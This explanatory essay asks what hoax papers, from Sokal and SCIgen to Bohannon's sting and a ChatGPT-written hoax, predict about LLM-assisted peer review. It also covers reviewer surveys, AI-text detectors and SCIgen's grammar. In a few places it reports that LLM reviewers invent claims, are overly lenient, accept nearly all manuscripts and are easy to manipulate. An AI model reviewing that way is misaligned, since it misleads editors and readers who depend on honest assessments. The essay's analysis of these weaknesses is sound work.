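# What hoax papers predict about LLM-assisted peer review

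## What peer review checks and where language models now take part

In peer review, scientific journals and conferences ask independent researchers to judge a manuscript before publishing it. Universities, funders and journalists give more credit to peer-reviewed papers, and for decades sceptics have tested whether the process deserves that credit by submitting papers they knew to be false or meaningless. Journals and conferences have accepted many of these hoax submissions, which differ from fraudulent papers in that their authors plan to reveal the deception.

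Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some reviewers have privately consulted large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text that write and answer in ordinary language. Some venues now have an LLM write a complete review. What the old hoaxes predict about these reviews depends on what reviewers check.

### From submission to decision

A manuscript submitted to a journal goes first to an editor, who is either a working scientist in the field or a member of the journal's staff. The editor can reject it without consulting anyone, which publishers call a desk rejection, or invite reviewers, usually two or three, who read it and return written reports with a recommendation. The editor isn't bound by the recommendations, but weighs the reports, which often disagree, and decides whether to accept, reject or ask for changes. If the editor asks for changes, the authors must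 answer every comment point by point, so a long list of idle criticisms makes real work for them, as the bioinformatician Li (2026) stresses in *Is AI review better than human review?*. The editor may then send the new version back to the same reviewers.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which run the same process once a year, on a fixed timetable and a much larger scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions, up from 6,538 in 2023. Its 17,886 reviewers included authors who had to serve because they had submitted papers. The 1,728 area chairs, who had about fourteen papers each on average, managed the reviewers, led the discussion of each paper and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs checked the borderline cases, and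 the program chairs made the final decisions, accepting 26.6% of the submissions.

The AISTATS 2027 *Call for Papers* sets out the schedule for another such conference, on AI and statistics. Authors submitted full papers by 6 October 2026, reviewers had three weeks from 15 October, and authors saw the reviews on 16 November and could write a rebuttal. Discussion ran until 3 December, and decisions follow on 20 January. Unlike a journal, the conference has no long cycle of revision, and authors whose papers are rejected usually submit to the next conference. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, almost always without pay.

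Authors can share a manuscript without waiting for peer review by posting it as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv or bioRxiv, where anyone can read and cite it. The server's staff remove submissions that clearly don't belong there but do little other checking. A preprint may later appear in a journal, often in a changed form, or it may remain a preprint.

### What reviewers take on trust

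Kim and colleagues describe peer review as evaluating the correctness, novelty and significance of research. In practice, reviewers read the paper and ask whether the method suits the question, whether the reported results support the conclusion, whether someone has done the work before, and whether a reader can follow it. ICML expected its reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but let them skip the appendices, where machine-learning authors often put their proofs and experimental details.

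Reviewers do not normally rerun the experiments, open the raw data, or contact the laboratory or hospital to confirm that the study took place. This is mostly for practical reasons, because a review takes hours, while repeating a study can take months and cost as much as the original. Some journals do have a statistician check the numbers, and some venues ask authors to deposit data and code, though this helps only if somebody opens the files.

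A reviewer who recommends acceptance therefore means that the work is sound if the authors did and saw what they report, and trusts in good faith that they did. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) forbids authors to fabricate or falsify data and punishes offenders it identifies, but its reviewers have no routine way to find out who has broken the rule.

Reviewers also assume that authors understand their own papers. In September 2026 an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reported inviting authors to discuss ten submissions. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. All ten papers were already heading for desk rejection, so the result can't show how common this is among ordinary submissions, but ordinary review never includes such a conversation.

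Human review also fails in ways that have nothing to do with trust. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement between reviewers, insufficient scrutiny and failure to detect major errors among its known faults. A careless or hurried reviewer misses visible errors, such as a total that does not add up, but even the most careful reviewer misses competently invented data. A language model can read every line, which may help with the first problem but not the second.

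### Four uses of a language model

An LLM-assisted review is any review for which an LLM read the manuscript or wrote part of the report. LLMs enter peer review in four ways. A reviewer may use one privately, against the venue's rules, or may use one for help that the rules permit. Organisers may add an official AI review to the human ones, and editors may screen submissions with an LLM before any reviewer sees them.

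Publishers have different rules on reviewers' use of generative AI, but for similar reasons. Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, reports in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025) that many journals tell reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. *Science* forbids these tools in peer review, while PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use them on their own comments, for example to translate or edit them. One concern is confidentiality, since nobody can be sure where an uploaded manuscript goes. Another is that paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship on them, could use the tools to manipulate reviews. Babker recounts in *AI-assisted peer review* (2026) that the US National Institutes of Health barred generative AI from its grant reviews in June 2023, citing confidentiality.

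Some venues let reviewers use language models but require evidence that the help was limited. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who let a model write or edit any part of a review to declare it and submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the model. Organisers can then compare the original with the final review, and may reject the reviewer's own papers if the two differ substantially.

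#### Private use against the rules

Reviewers who break a ban on LLMs seldom say so, so the figures come from anonymous surveys and from software that estimates who wrote a text. ICML 2026 ran a strict and a permissive policy side by side. In a survey afterwards by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the strict policy, which banned LLMs, admitted using one. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to help them understand a paper and polish a review, but not to delegate judgement, and 36.5% of the reviewers under it admitted at least one forbidden use. The true shares are probably higher. A detector made by Pangram Labs classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, although 77.5% of the surveyed reviewers there reported no LLM use. Grammar checkers, which the ban exempted, might explain a little of that gap.

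Pangram also produced the most widely quoted estimate, that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Pangram ran ICLR's public reviews through a model that sorts texts into five grades, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported 15,899 reviews in the fully AI-generated grade and some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, gives the total number of reviews as 75,800, and ICLR (2026) later counted 76,139. Both totals give 21%. As a control, Emi ran the model on reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it graded none of them fully AI-generated.

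The control is good evidence that the software rarely mistakes a purely human review for a machine's. But the 21% is likely too high, because the software can label mixed reviews as AI-written. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs rework human reviews from 2017 or earlier to different degrees. When a model expanded a reviewer's own key points into a full report, Pangram's detector labelled 92.6% of the results as AI-written and only 5.8% as mixed. It also labelled as AI-written 3.1% of the reviews that a model had merely polished. So some of the 15,899 reviews probably express a human's judgement in text written by a model. Disguised AI text causes an error of unknown size in the other direction. After Saha and colleagues passed machine-written reviews through a commercial tool that disguises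 such text, Pangram labelled only 44.6% of them as AI-written and another 48.2% as mixed.

A separate detector gave a similar estimate. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and on reviews generated by a single LLM, then applied it to samples from later years. It flagged almost nothing before 2024. For 2025, it classed 392 of 1,961 ICLR reviews (about 20%) and 50 of 406 reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* (about 12%) as AI-generated. Shen and Wang acknowledge that because they trained the classifier on one model's output, it may work less well on others, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) had estimated that LLMs substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four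 AI conferences in the year after ChatGPT's release.

#### Permitted help

Surveys of reviewers find much higher rates of AI use than declarations do, but they rarely separate permitted use from forbidden use. The publisher Frontiers (2025) surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 for *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, many of them to draft reports or summarise findings. IOP Publishing (2025) surveyed physical scientists and found that 32% did. Their most common use was to have a model improve the grammar and flow of a review they had already written, which many publishers allow if the reviewer discloses it. The next most common was to have a model digest or summarise the manuscript. This usually means uploading it, which most publishers forbid.

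The same scientists were less keen on the practice when their own papers were under review. About 57% would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write the reports, and 42% would be unhappy if reviewers used it only to augment them.

Very few reviewers declare AI use. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked both authors and reviewers about it since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers submissions to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. Among reviewers, the highest share at any journal was 0.9%. Perlis and colleagues think underreporting is likely, and suggest that reviewers may keep quiet because the guidance forbids such use. Medicine may well lag behind machine learning, but differences between fields can't explain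 a gap as wide as that between under 1% and a third or a half. Editors who rely on declarations currently know very little about how their reviews are written.

#### Official AI reviews and screening by editors

Official AI reviews are easier to count because organisers announce them. The AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In July 2026, TMLR began an experiment in which every submission receives an AI review that assesses only soundness. AISTATS is scheduled to release an "AI review" to authors together with the human reports. In all three cases, the organisers choose the system, and authors know that a model has reviewed their paper.

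Screening by editors is the least visible of the four. Babker lists checks for copied text, missing reporting elements and formatting, along with sorting submissions before review. Many such checks are older than LLMs and do not need one. Hoch defends in-house AI tools, arguing that a journal can run them in a controlled environment where confidential text does not leak into training data. In 2026, ICLR's organisers used an automated system to look for references to publications that do not exist, had humans check what it flagged, and desk-rejected the papers confirmed to contain made-up references. No good figure exists for how many journals screen with LLMs. NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*, an article on the Frontiers survey, reports that 75% of researchers cannot tell whether journals use AI.

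### The argument from hoaxes to language models

The hoaxes seem to support a prediction about all this, by an argument with three premises.

Hoax papers may have been accepted because reviewers judge whether a paper looks sound and take its data on trust. Other possible explanations are that nobody read the papers, or that the venue accepted anything submitted with a fee. If neglect explains most of the acceptances, they are poor evidence about careful review by a person or a program.

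Given only the manuscript, an LLM cannot check what happened in the laboratory any more than a human reviewer can, and it cannot readily distinguish invented numbers from measured ones if they are consistent. It may do better than human reviewers on fakes that contain checkable errors, because it can quickly look up every reference and recompute every total if its operators give it the tools and ask it to. Human reviewers mostly do neither.

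LLMs add their own weaknesses to peer review. King and Worthington's list of reported problems includes invented claims, excessive leniency and vulnerability to manipulation. Ananya (2026) covered the last of these in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Verma and colleagues measured leniency by having six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted under a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the two strictest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact rates are dated.

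The conclusion is that old kinds of fake paper will still pass review and that new kinds will join them. Either prediction could be true without the other. New kinds of fake require only that LLMs have weaknesses of their own. Whether the old kinds still pass depends on why reviewers accepted them. An LLM that reads every line could stop many of the papers that got through because reviewers were inattentive, but it couldn't tell from the manuscript alone that a plausible experiment never happened.

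## Hoax submissions and what an acceptance proves

When hoaxers come forward, they reveal exactly what was false in the submission and often what the reviewers wrote about it. People who commit fraud, such as paper mill customers, rarely disclose this because they need readers to keep believing the paper.

In an agreed test, researchers tell the venue's organisers beforehand that false or machine-written papers are coming, and the organisers consent, though individual reviewers may not know which papers they are. These labels don't depend on who or what wrote the text. A generated paper, meaning one whose text came from a program, can be a hoax, a fraud or an honest report of real work.

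Readers can't see an author's intent, so they can't tell a hoax from a fraud until the hoaxer confesses. In 1974 the doctor Elaine Murphy sent the *British Medical Journal* a case report on "cello scrotum", a condition she had made up, and she didn't admit the joke until 2009.

### Sokal's parody

The best-known hoax was published without peer review. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article on quantum gravity in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies. He then revealed in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that the article was a parody, written to test whether the editors would publish nonsense if it sounded good and flattered their political views.

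In his article, Sokal declared without argument that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. He also wrote that quantum field theory confirmed the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's speculations, and he linked feminist politics to the axiom of equality in set theory, which states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. He thought any undergraduate studying physics or mathematics should have recognised the spoof. But the references were real and the quotations accurate, so checking the bibliography would have found nothing wrong.

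The editors did not ask a physicist or any other outside referee to read the article. New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair* records their defence that *Social Text* was a journal of open intellectual inquiry and that Sokal had not offered the article as a contribution to physics. It also attributes the acceptance to Sokal's credentials. This weakens his own explanation, because a single acceptance cannot show whether the style, the politics or a physics professor's agreement persuaded the editors. Sokal admitted that his experiment had no control. But he did show that these editors would publish claims about physics that they could not judge and had not asked anyone else to judge.

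### Papers with no meaning at all

Sokal had to learn the vocabulary of a field to parody it. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT automated the parody with SCIgen, a program that produces random computer-science prose, and submitted one of its papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers accepted it although none of the three assigned reviewers had returned an opinion.

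*'Predatory' open access*, a study of the market for low-quality journals, recounts how Phil Davis and a colleague sent software-generated nonsense to a Bentham journal in 2009. The journal accepted it on the condition that they first pay $800. In 2014 Mark Shrime, then a graduate student at Harvard, sent a randomly generated paper about cocoa extract in breakfast cereal to 37 medical journals, and 17 accepted it. In 2016 Christoph Bartneck, an academic in New Zealand, used Apple's autocomplete to write a submission to a nuclear physics conference. The organisers accepted it within three hours and asked for a registration fee of $1,099.

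Anyone who reads a page of such a paper can tell that it is meaningless, so whoever accepted it either did not read it or did not care. These cases therefore don't show how well an attentive reviewer judges a paper. *‘Predatory’ open access* adds that such tests reveal little about the scientific quality of the average paper in the same journals, whose other authors may well have done honest work.

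### Bohannon's cancer drug

John Bohannon, a journalist with a doctorate in molecular biology, ran a much larger hoax for the journal *Science*. His article, *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), is unusual in reporting the rejections as well as the acceptances. He was investigating open-access journals, which are free to read, particularly those that charge authors a fee on acceptance. One such journal had accepted a paper by the Nigerian biologist Aline Noutcha and then asked her for a fee that its publisher's website did not mention.

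Bohannon chose journals from two lists. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) was the standard register of credible titles. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian, kept a list of publishers he considered predatory, for reasons such as undisclosed charges and obscure editorial boards. Bohannon removed publishers that had no suitable journal in English or no standard fee. Of the 304 that remained, 167 were only in the DOAJ, 121 were only on Beall's list and 16 were on both. He sent one paper to one journal from each publisher.

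All the journals received versions of the same paper, in which a program had filled in a different molecule, lichen and type of cancer cell. In each version, the molecule slowed the growth of cancer cells and made them more sensitive to radiation, and each version had the same mistakes:

- The caption of the first graph promised an effect that depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose, over a range of five orders of magnitude.
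- Bohannon's imaginary researchers had dissolved the molecule in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, which poisons cells, and had given the comparison cells none of that liquid.
- In the radiation experiment, they had not irradiated the comparison cells at all.

Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard read drafts and helped Bohannon make the errors obvious but dull, because early versions were so odd that they looked like possible discoveries. He invented the authors and their African institutions, hoping this would make editors less suspicious when they found no trace of them online. If a reviewer raised a serious scientific problem, he sent back a version with cosmetic changes that kept the fatal flaws. Once a journal accepted the paper, he withdrew it.

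Reviewers could find all of these flaws in the manuscript without visiting a laboratory or doubting anyone's honesty, because the experiment would have been worthless even if it had taken place exactly as described.

### What to divide by

By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned websites. The acceptance rate depends on which of these submissions one counts.

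| Submissions counted | Number | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 304 | 157 | 52% |
| With a final decision | 255 | 157 | 62% |
| With any visible review | 106 | about 74 | 70% |
| With a review that named a scientific problem | 36 | 16 | 44% |

The usual headline figure, that about 60% of the journals accepted the paper, counts only journals that reached a decision. That seems fair, since journals with abandoned websites couldn't have reviewed it. But the figure is weak evidence about reviewers, because about 60% of all the decisions came with no sign of review. Of the 157 acceptances, roughly 83 had no visible review, and about 58 more followed a review that did not mention the paper's scientific problems. Most reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language.

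In the remaining 16 acceptances, reviewers had found at least one of the flaws and editors accepted the paper anyway, so a better reviewer, whether a person or a program, would have made no difference. The fee gave these journals a reason to ignore flaws, and some editors did so even when the author reported them. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) describes an editor who replied that a correction would be enough after the supposed author told him the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted.

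Reviewers named a scientific problem in 36 of the 106 visible reviews (34%). This is the closest the data come to measuring reviewers' skill, but it is a rough measure, because nobody knows who wrote the other 70 reviews or whether those reviewers had any scientific training. Experiments that plant errors in papers sent to known reviewers measure skill much better.

A rejection does not prove that anyone noticed the flaws, either. Big Think's *Science’s Peer Review Sting* lists 20 journals that rejected the paper after substantial review. For the other 78 rejections, there is no evidence that a reviewer spotted the problems. Bohannon took rejection without review as a sign that the editor had examined the paper and found it wanting. This was probably right sometimes, but the journals that Big Think lists as rejecting it without review include *Algae*, *Neurosurgical Focus* and the *Journal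 of Tropical Agriculture*, whose editors may have thought that a cancer drug from a lichen was outside their subject.

Acceptance rates also varied with the kind of journal. Of the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, against 45% of those in the DOAJ. *Stress testing journals* (Cobey, Rice and colleagues, 2020) calculates the rates from all submissions instead, which gives 69% for publishers only on Beall's list and 38% for those only in the DOAJ.

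The acceptance rate was far lower among journals that had already passed some outside scrutiny. The science blog NeuroDojo (2013) reports an analysis by Brian Wood of journals in *Journal Citation Reports*, the index that publishes impact factors, a measure of how often a journal is cited. Only three of the indexed journals, or 7%, accepted the paper, against 57% of the rest. A reader's comment under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) gives similar figures for the Web of Science, a related index. Three journals in that index accepted the paper and 36 rejected it, an acceptance rate of 8%, compared with 71% for the other journals that reached a decision.

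### The "grievance studies" papers

Bohannon's hoax mostly reached journals that barely reviewed it. James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian instead targeted respected journals that used referees. Lindsay has a doctorate in mathematics, Pluckrose edited the magazine *Areo*, and Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University. In 2017 and 2018 they submitted 20 hoax papers under pseudonyms to journals in gender studies, sexuality studies and neighbouring fields, which they called "grievance studies". In their *Areo* article, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), they wrote that many people already saw a lack of rigour in these fields but that strong evidence was missing.

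The journal *Gender, Place and Culture* published a hoax paper on "rape culture" among dogs in urban parks. Another paper defended fat bodybuilding, and a third, for the social-work journal *Affilia*, reworked a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in feminist terms. Critics on social media attacked the dog-park paper, a *Wall Street Journal* writer investigated, and the hoaxers had to stop early. By then, according to *Times Higher Education*, journals had accepted seven papers and put four of those online, seven more were still "in play", and the hoaxers had given up on six.

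The seven accepted papers are 35% of all the papers, or 54% of the 13 that had a final outcome. Both rates count papers rather than journals' decisions, so a paper that one journal rejected and another accepted appears only as an acceptance. The hoaxers also sometimes overstated how many papers had been published. In Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote that journals had published seven of the papers, although three of those had been accepted but not yet published when the hoax ended.

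It is harder to say what was false in these papers than in Bohannon's. Some reported invented observations. Others relied on arguments the hoaxers thought ridiculous, and a reviewer who finds such an argument interesting has not necessarily missed an error. One critic who read the fat-bodybuilding paper with some scepticism came to agree with many of the field's arguments. Cole, in *The Grievance Studies Affair; One Funeral at a Time*, says the project tested whether editors and reviewers would support "ludicrous" ideas. How much such a test shows depends on whether the ideas really are ludicrous.

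The content of the accepted papers is also disputed. According to a referee's report on *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, the article argues that the hoaxers falsely claimed to have got sections of *Mein Kampf* past journals by swapping a few words. The referee adds that the hoaxers exaggerated how absurd or abhorrent other accepted papers were, for example by claiming that one endorsed chaining students to a classroom floor. If so, the reviewers approved less extreme papers than the public heard about.

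Lagerspetz (2021) assessed the project's design in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* and concluded that it failed to produce the evidence it was meant to. But he found two useful patterns. Journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the hoaxes, much as in Bohannon's results, and papers that reported empirical data were more likely to be accepted. The second pattern is what we would expect if reviewers take reported data on trust, since invented data would then make a weak argument look stronger. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the project had just 20 papers and no sincere ones for comparison.

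### Two papers written by machines

By 2025 a hoaxer could have a chatbot write the paper. Pascual Diago, who teaches mathematics education at the University of Valencia, describes doing this in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*. He had tired of invitations from journals he had never heard of, and in October 2025 he answered one from the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* with a proposal that ChatGPT had written. It claimed that teaching mathematical models to patients in late pregnancy reduced birth anxiety and induced mild cravings for prime numbers. When the journal asked for a full article, ChatGPT wrote that too. Diago made sure that the graphs explained nothing and that the references included authors called Sneakydez and Cheatillo.

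The reviewer called the manuscript "fairly written and interesting," recommended acceptance with minor changes, and asked Diago to cite papers from unrelated chemistry journals. Five minutes later, Diago returned the same file with random passages highlighted in yellow and a few more invented references. The journal accepted it within the hour and sent him an invoice for $2,949. He never paid, but the journal published the paper anyway. A reader of his account noticed that the four papers the reviewer had recommended shared an author, so somebody may have been using the review to collect citations.

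Diago revealed the deception himself and took no credit for the paper, so it was a hoax. *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, instead treats the case as an example of how AI can facilitate "academic fraud". The result didn't depend on AI, since venues of this sort had been accepting SCIgen's random prose twenty years earlier.

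The same year, Sakana AI, a company based in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the consent of the conference and the workshop's organisers. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed. The system had run real experiments and reported the results, and nobody had planted anything false for the reviewers to find, so their favourable scores were not a mistake in the way that Diago's acceptance was. Workshops also have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference.

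### Objections and the hoaxers' replies

#### Weak venues

Critics accused Bohannon of looking for failure where he was sure to find it. *Lessons from the faux journal investigation* (Blogs.Harvard, 2013) argues that the outlets he exposed are "faux journals" that collect fees and perform no peer review. Walt Crawford, in an analysis announced on the website Digital Scholarship, spent three minutes per journal checking whether an author would find it plausible. He asked whether the true finding might be 17 acceptances among 62 journals, or 27%.

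In an interview, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), Bohannon replied that he had approached every English-language publisher that charged such fees and had a journal in a suitable field, rather than a sample, and that nearly half of those in the DOAJ had failed. That answers the charge of biased selection, at least for the publishers his two lists covered. He was more sympathetic to Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, who argued that the journals that accepted the paper did not matter. Bohannon agreed that the acceptance rate might fall if journals were weighted by how much they publish, but said that nobody had done the work.

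The available evidence favours Eisen. Bohannon's main figures gave Hindawi, which ran 559 journals, the same weight as a publisher with one. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's 2013 article about the hoax, who had co-written an earlier survey of fee-charging journals, wrote that 78% of the surveyed journals' articles had appeared in those covered by *Journal Citation Reports* or Scopus, another selective index. If most articles appear in indexed journals, and few indexed journals accepted the hoax, then venues like those that fooled Noutcha publish a much smaller share of the literature than a 62% acceptance rate would suggest.

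#### Missing controls

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals are worse. Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013) make this point in *Passing the test*, although their own journal, *Biology Open*, had rejected his hoax paper. Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* notes that *Science* is itself a subscription journal, under pressure from the open-access movement. Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals, but that they often take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year. In the later interview he compared his study to measuring how many zebras have a disease, which doesn't require testing horses. This is a good defence of his claim about fee-charging journals, but his results cannot show that fees cause bad review or how often peer review fails in general.

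With the approval of a research ethics board, Cobey and colleagues sent 602 biomedical journals an article that *Nature* had already published. About 200 were subscription journals, 200 were open-access and 200 were presumed predatory. Within about a month, 308 journals had responded. Only four had accepted the article, and all four were presumed predatory.

This result is not comparable with Bohannon's, although it looks far more reassuring. The article was sound, so Cobey and colleagues were testing whether journals notice a duplicate, not whether they recognise bad science. They also stopped counting 32 days after the last submission. Bohannon's acceptances took 40 days on average and his rejections 24, so an early cut-off probably misses more acceptances than rejections.

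None of the hoaxers sent the same venues a sound paper for comparison. If Bohannon had also submitted a version with proper controls, he could have shown whether journals preferred it to the bad one. The DOAJ publishers accepted his worthless paper 45% of the time, while *Biology Open*, a serious journal, accepts about half of its submissions, according to Hackett and colleagues. The DOAJ publishers' review may have hardly separated good papers from bad, but we can't tell without knowing how often they would have accepted a sound one.

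#### Hoaxes that failed

The public hears mostly about successful hoaxes. If *Social Text* had turned Sokal down, he would have had little to reveal, and Diago assumed at one point that the journal's reviewers would end his experiment. Nobody knows how many other spoofs were rejected and forgotten. A single acceptance therefore proves that a venue can fail, but it doesn't show how often venues do. Shrime, Bohannon and the grievance studies team counted their attempts, so their results deserve more weight than a list of famous successes.

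#### Deception without consent

In most hoaxes, editors and reviewers worked on a false paper without having agreed to be tested. Sokal accepted that deception undermines the trust scholars depend on. He defended his hoax by saying that he had invented no sources or quotations, and that editors should judge an argument regardless of whether its author believes it. That defence works well for an essay but would not work for a paper with invented data, because the value of data depends entirely on the author's honesty.

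Bohannon defended his hoax as investigative journalism and cited the Harvard bioethicist Dan Wikler, who saw no violation of the rules on research with human subjects. The choice of African names caused more anger, and Bohannon says the DOAJ accused him of racism. He replied that he was reproducing the experience of an African scientist, and that a European institution with no online presence would have raised suspicion immediately. Malcolm Lader, whose journal had accepted the paper, said the hoax damaged trust in research from disadvantaged countries. That harm is real, and it is most likely to affect honest researchers at little-known universities.

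Portland State found that Boghossian had violated other people's rights, according to a headline listed by FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. By contrast, Cobey and colleagues obtained ethical approval for their deception, which shows that a test without prior consent can still have outside oversight. They also sent every journal an explanation afterwards.

A hoaxer who does not withdraw an accepted paper may also pollute the literature. Readers of Diago's account found that OpenAlex, a public index of research, had listed his paper and recorded its citations of two irrelevant articles. The journal had mistakenly printed his title on the pages of someone else's article. Withdrawing each paper on acceptance, as Bohannon did, largely avoids such damage.

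#### One field singled out

Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), in a London School of Economics blog post, place the grievance studies project in a longer history of attacks on research into gender, sexuality and race. The hoaxers answered that they were exposing scholars who put politics before honest inquiry. Whatever their motives, they sent their papers only to fields they already distrusted, so they could not show that those fields were easier to fool than others. Retraction Watch describes a case outside the humanities, in which the subscription journal *Applied Mathematics Letters* published a paper and later retracted it because it made "no sense mathematically".

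### Reviewers or venues

The famous hoaxes mostly tested editors and venues rather than reviewers. Sokal tested the editors of a journal that did not use referees. The SCIgen students, Bartneck and Diago tested venues that could accept a submission without anyone seriously reading it, as did Bohannon in most of his acceptances. These results help people decide which venues to trust. After Bohannon's report, the DOAJ removed 114 journals and the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association expelled two publishers. But the hoaxes are poor evidence about careful review, whether by people or by language models. Even if an LLM flagged every error in Bohannon's paper, an editor who wanted the fee could still accept it.

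The smaller number of hoaxes that reached reviewers support different predictions about AI reviewers. Bohannon's reviewers missed or ignored flaws that were plain in the manuscript, and a model that reads every line has a fair chance of doing better. Some of the data in the grievance studies papers were invented, and reviewers had no practical way to check them. An AI reviewer that receives only the manuscript would have the same problem. So the prediction that plausible fakes will get past AI reviewers rests much more on a few invented datasets in one group of fields than on the many absurd papers that journals and conferences have accepted.

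## Tools that recognise fake papers

Researchers and publishers developed two kinds of software to detect fake papers because venues kept accepting papers that nobody seems to have read. A signature detector looks for marks that a fake's generator leaves in the text, such as a stock phrase or an unusually small vocabulary. A content check tests whether a claim in the paper is true, for example whether a work in its bibliography exists.

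The first tools were signature detectors, which did well against SCIgen. But a signature detector can be very accurate against one generator and useless against the next. Papers from paper mills are harder to recognise than SCIgen's, and LLM text is harder still, which makes content checks more important. A content check works no matter who or what wrote the paper, but only on claims that somebody can look up.

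### How SCIgen writes a sentence

SCIgen uses a formal grammar, a list of rules for replacing placeholders with words or with further placeholders. Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, explain the idea with a grammar that imitates Churchill's "We shall fight on the beaches" speech. A version cut down to two lines looks like this:

```
SENTENCE → We shall VERB in the PLACE.
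VERB → fight | dance | dig      PLACE → seas | hills | streets
```

The program starts with SENTENCE, copies the fixed words and replaces each placeholder with a random choice from its options. It may write "We shall fight in the hills" or "We shall dig in the seas". It can only ever produce nine different sentences from ten different words, and "shall" always makes up exactly a sixth of the text.

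SCIgen has far more rules but works the same way. One of its opening sentences has the form "Many … would agree that, had it not been for …", and the program fills the gaps with a kind of scientist and a technical noun. The sections come in nearly the same order every time, with formulae, graphs and a bibliography at the end. People wrote the fixed parts, so the sentences are grammatical and sound like computer science, which can fool a reader who only skims.

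But this limited stock of parts also makes the text easy for software to recognise. Labbé and colleagues found that 10,000-word stretches of real computer-science papers contained 2,178 different words on average, while SCIgen's contained 1,539, about 30% fewer. Text from Mathgen, an adaptation of SCIgen that writes mathematics, contained only 1,254. SCIgen's sentences were also shorter, averaging 13.7 words against 17.3 in the real papers. They were more uniform in length too, whereas human authors wrote many short sentences and some very long ones.

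### Labbé's distance measure

Since a generator resembles a single author who always writes about the same subject, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, could detect its papers with a method for identifying authors. The method ignores meaning and word order, and compares how often each word occurs:

1. Convert both papers to plain text, which removes the figures and formulae, and count every word.
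2. If one paper is longer, scale its counts down so that both have the same total. If paper A has 3,000 words and paper B has 6,000, halve every count in B.
3. For each word that occurs in either paper, take the difference between the two counts. Add up the differences and divide by the combined length of the two papers.
4. Repeat this for every known fake in a collection, and keep the smallest distance.
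5. Flag the paper if that distance is below a chosen threshold.

The formula for the third step is:

```
d(A, B) = Σ |F_i(A) − F_i(B)| / (N(A) + N(B))
```

F_i(A) is the number of times word i occurs in A, N(A) is the total number of words in A, and the figures for B are the scaled ones. The distance is 0 if both papers use the same words equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Two sentences from the toy grammar show how the distance is calculated. "We shall fight in the hills" and "We shall dance in the hills" have six words each and differ only in "fight" and "dance". The differences add up to 2, so the distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. The first sentence and "Reviewers read the paper with care" share only the word "the", so the differences add up to 10 and the distance is 10/12, or about 0.83. Real comparisons need whole papers, because chance affects short texts too much.

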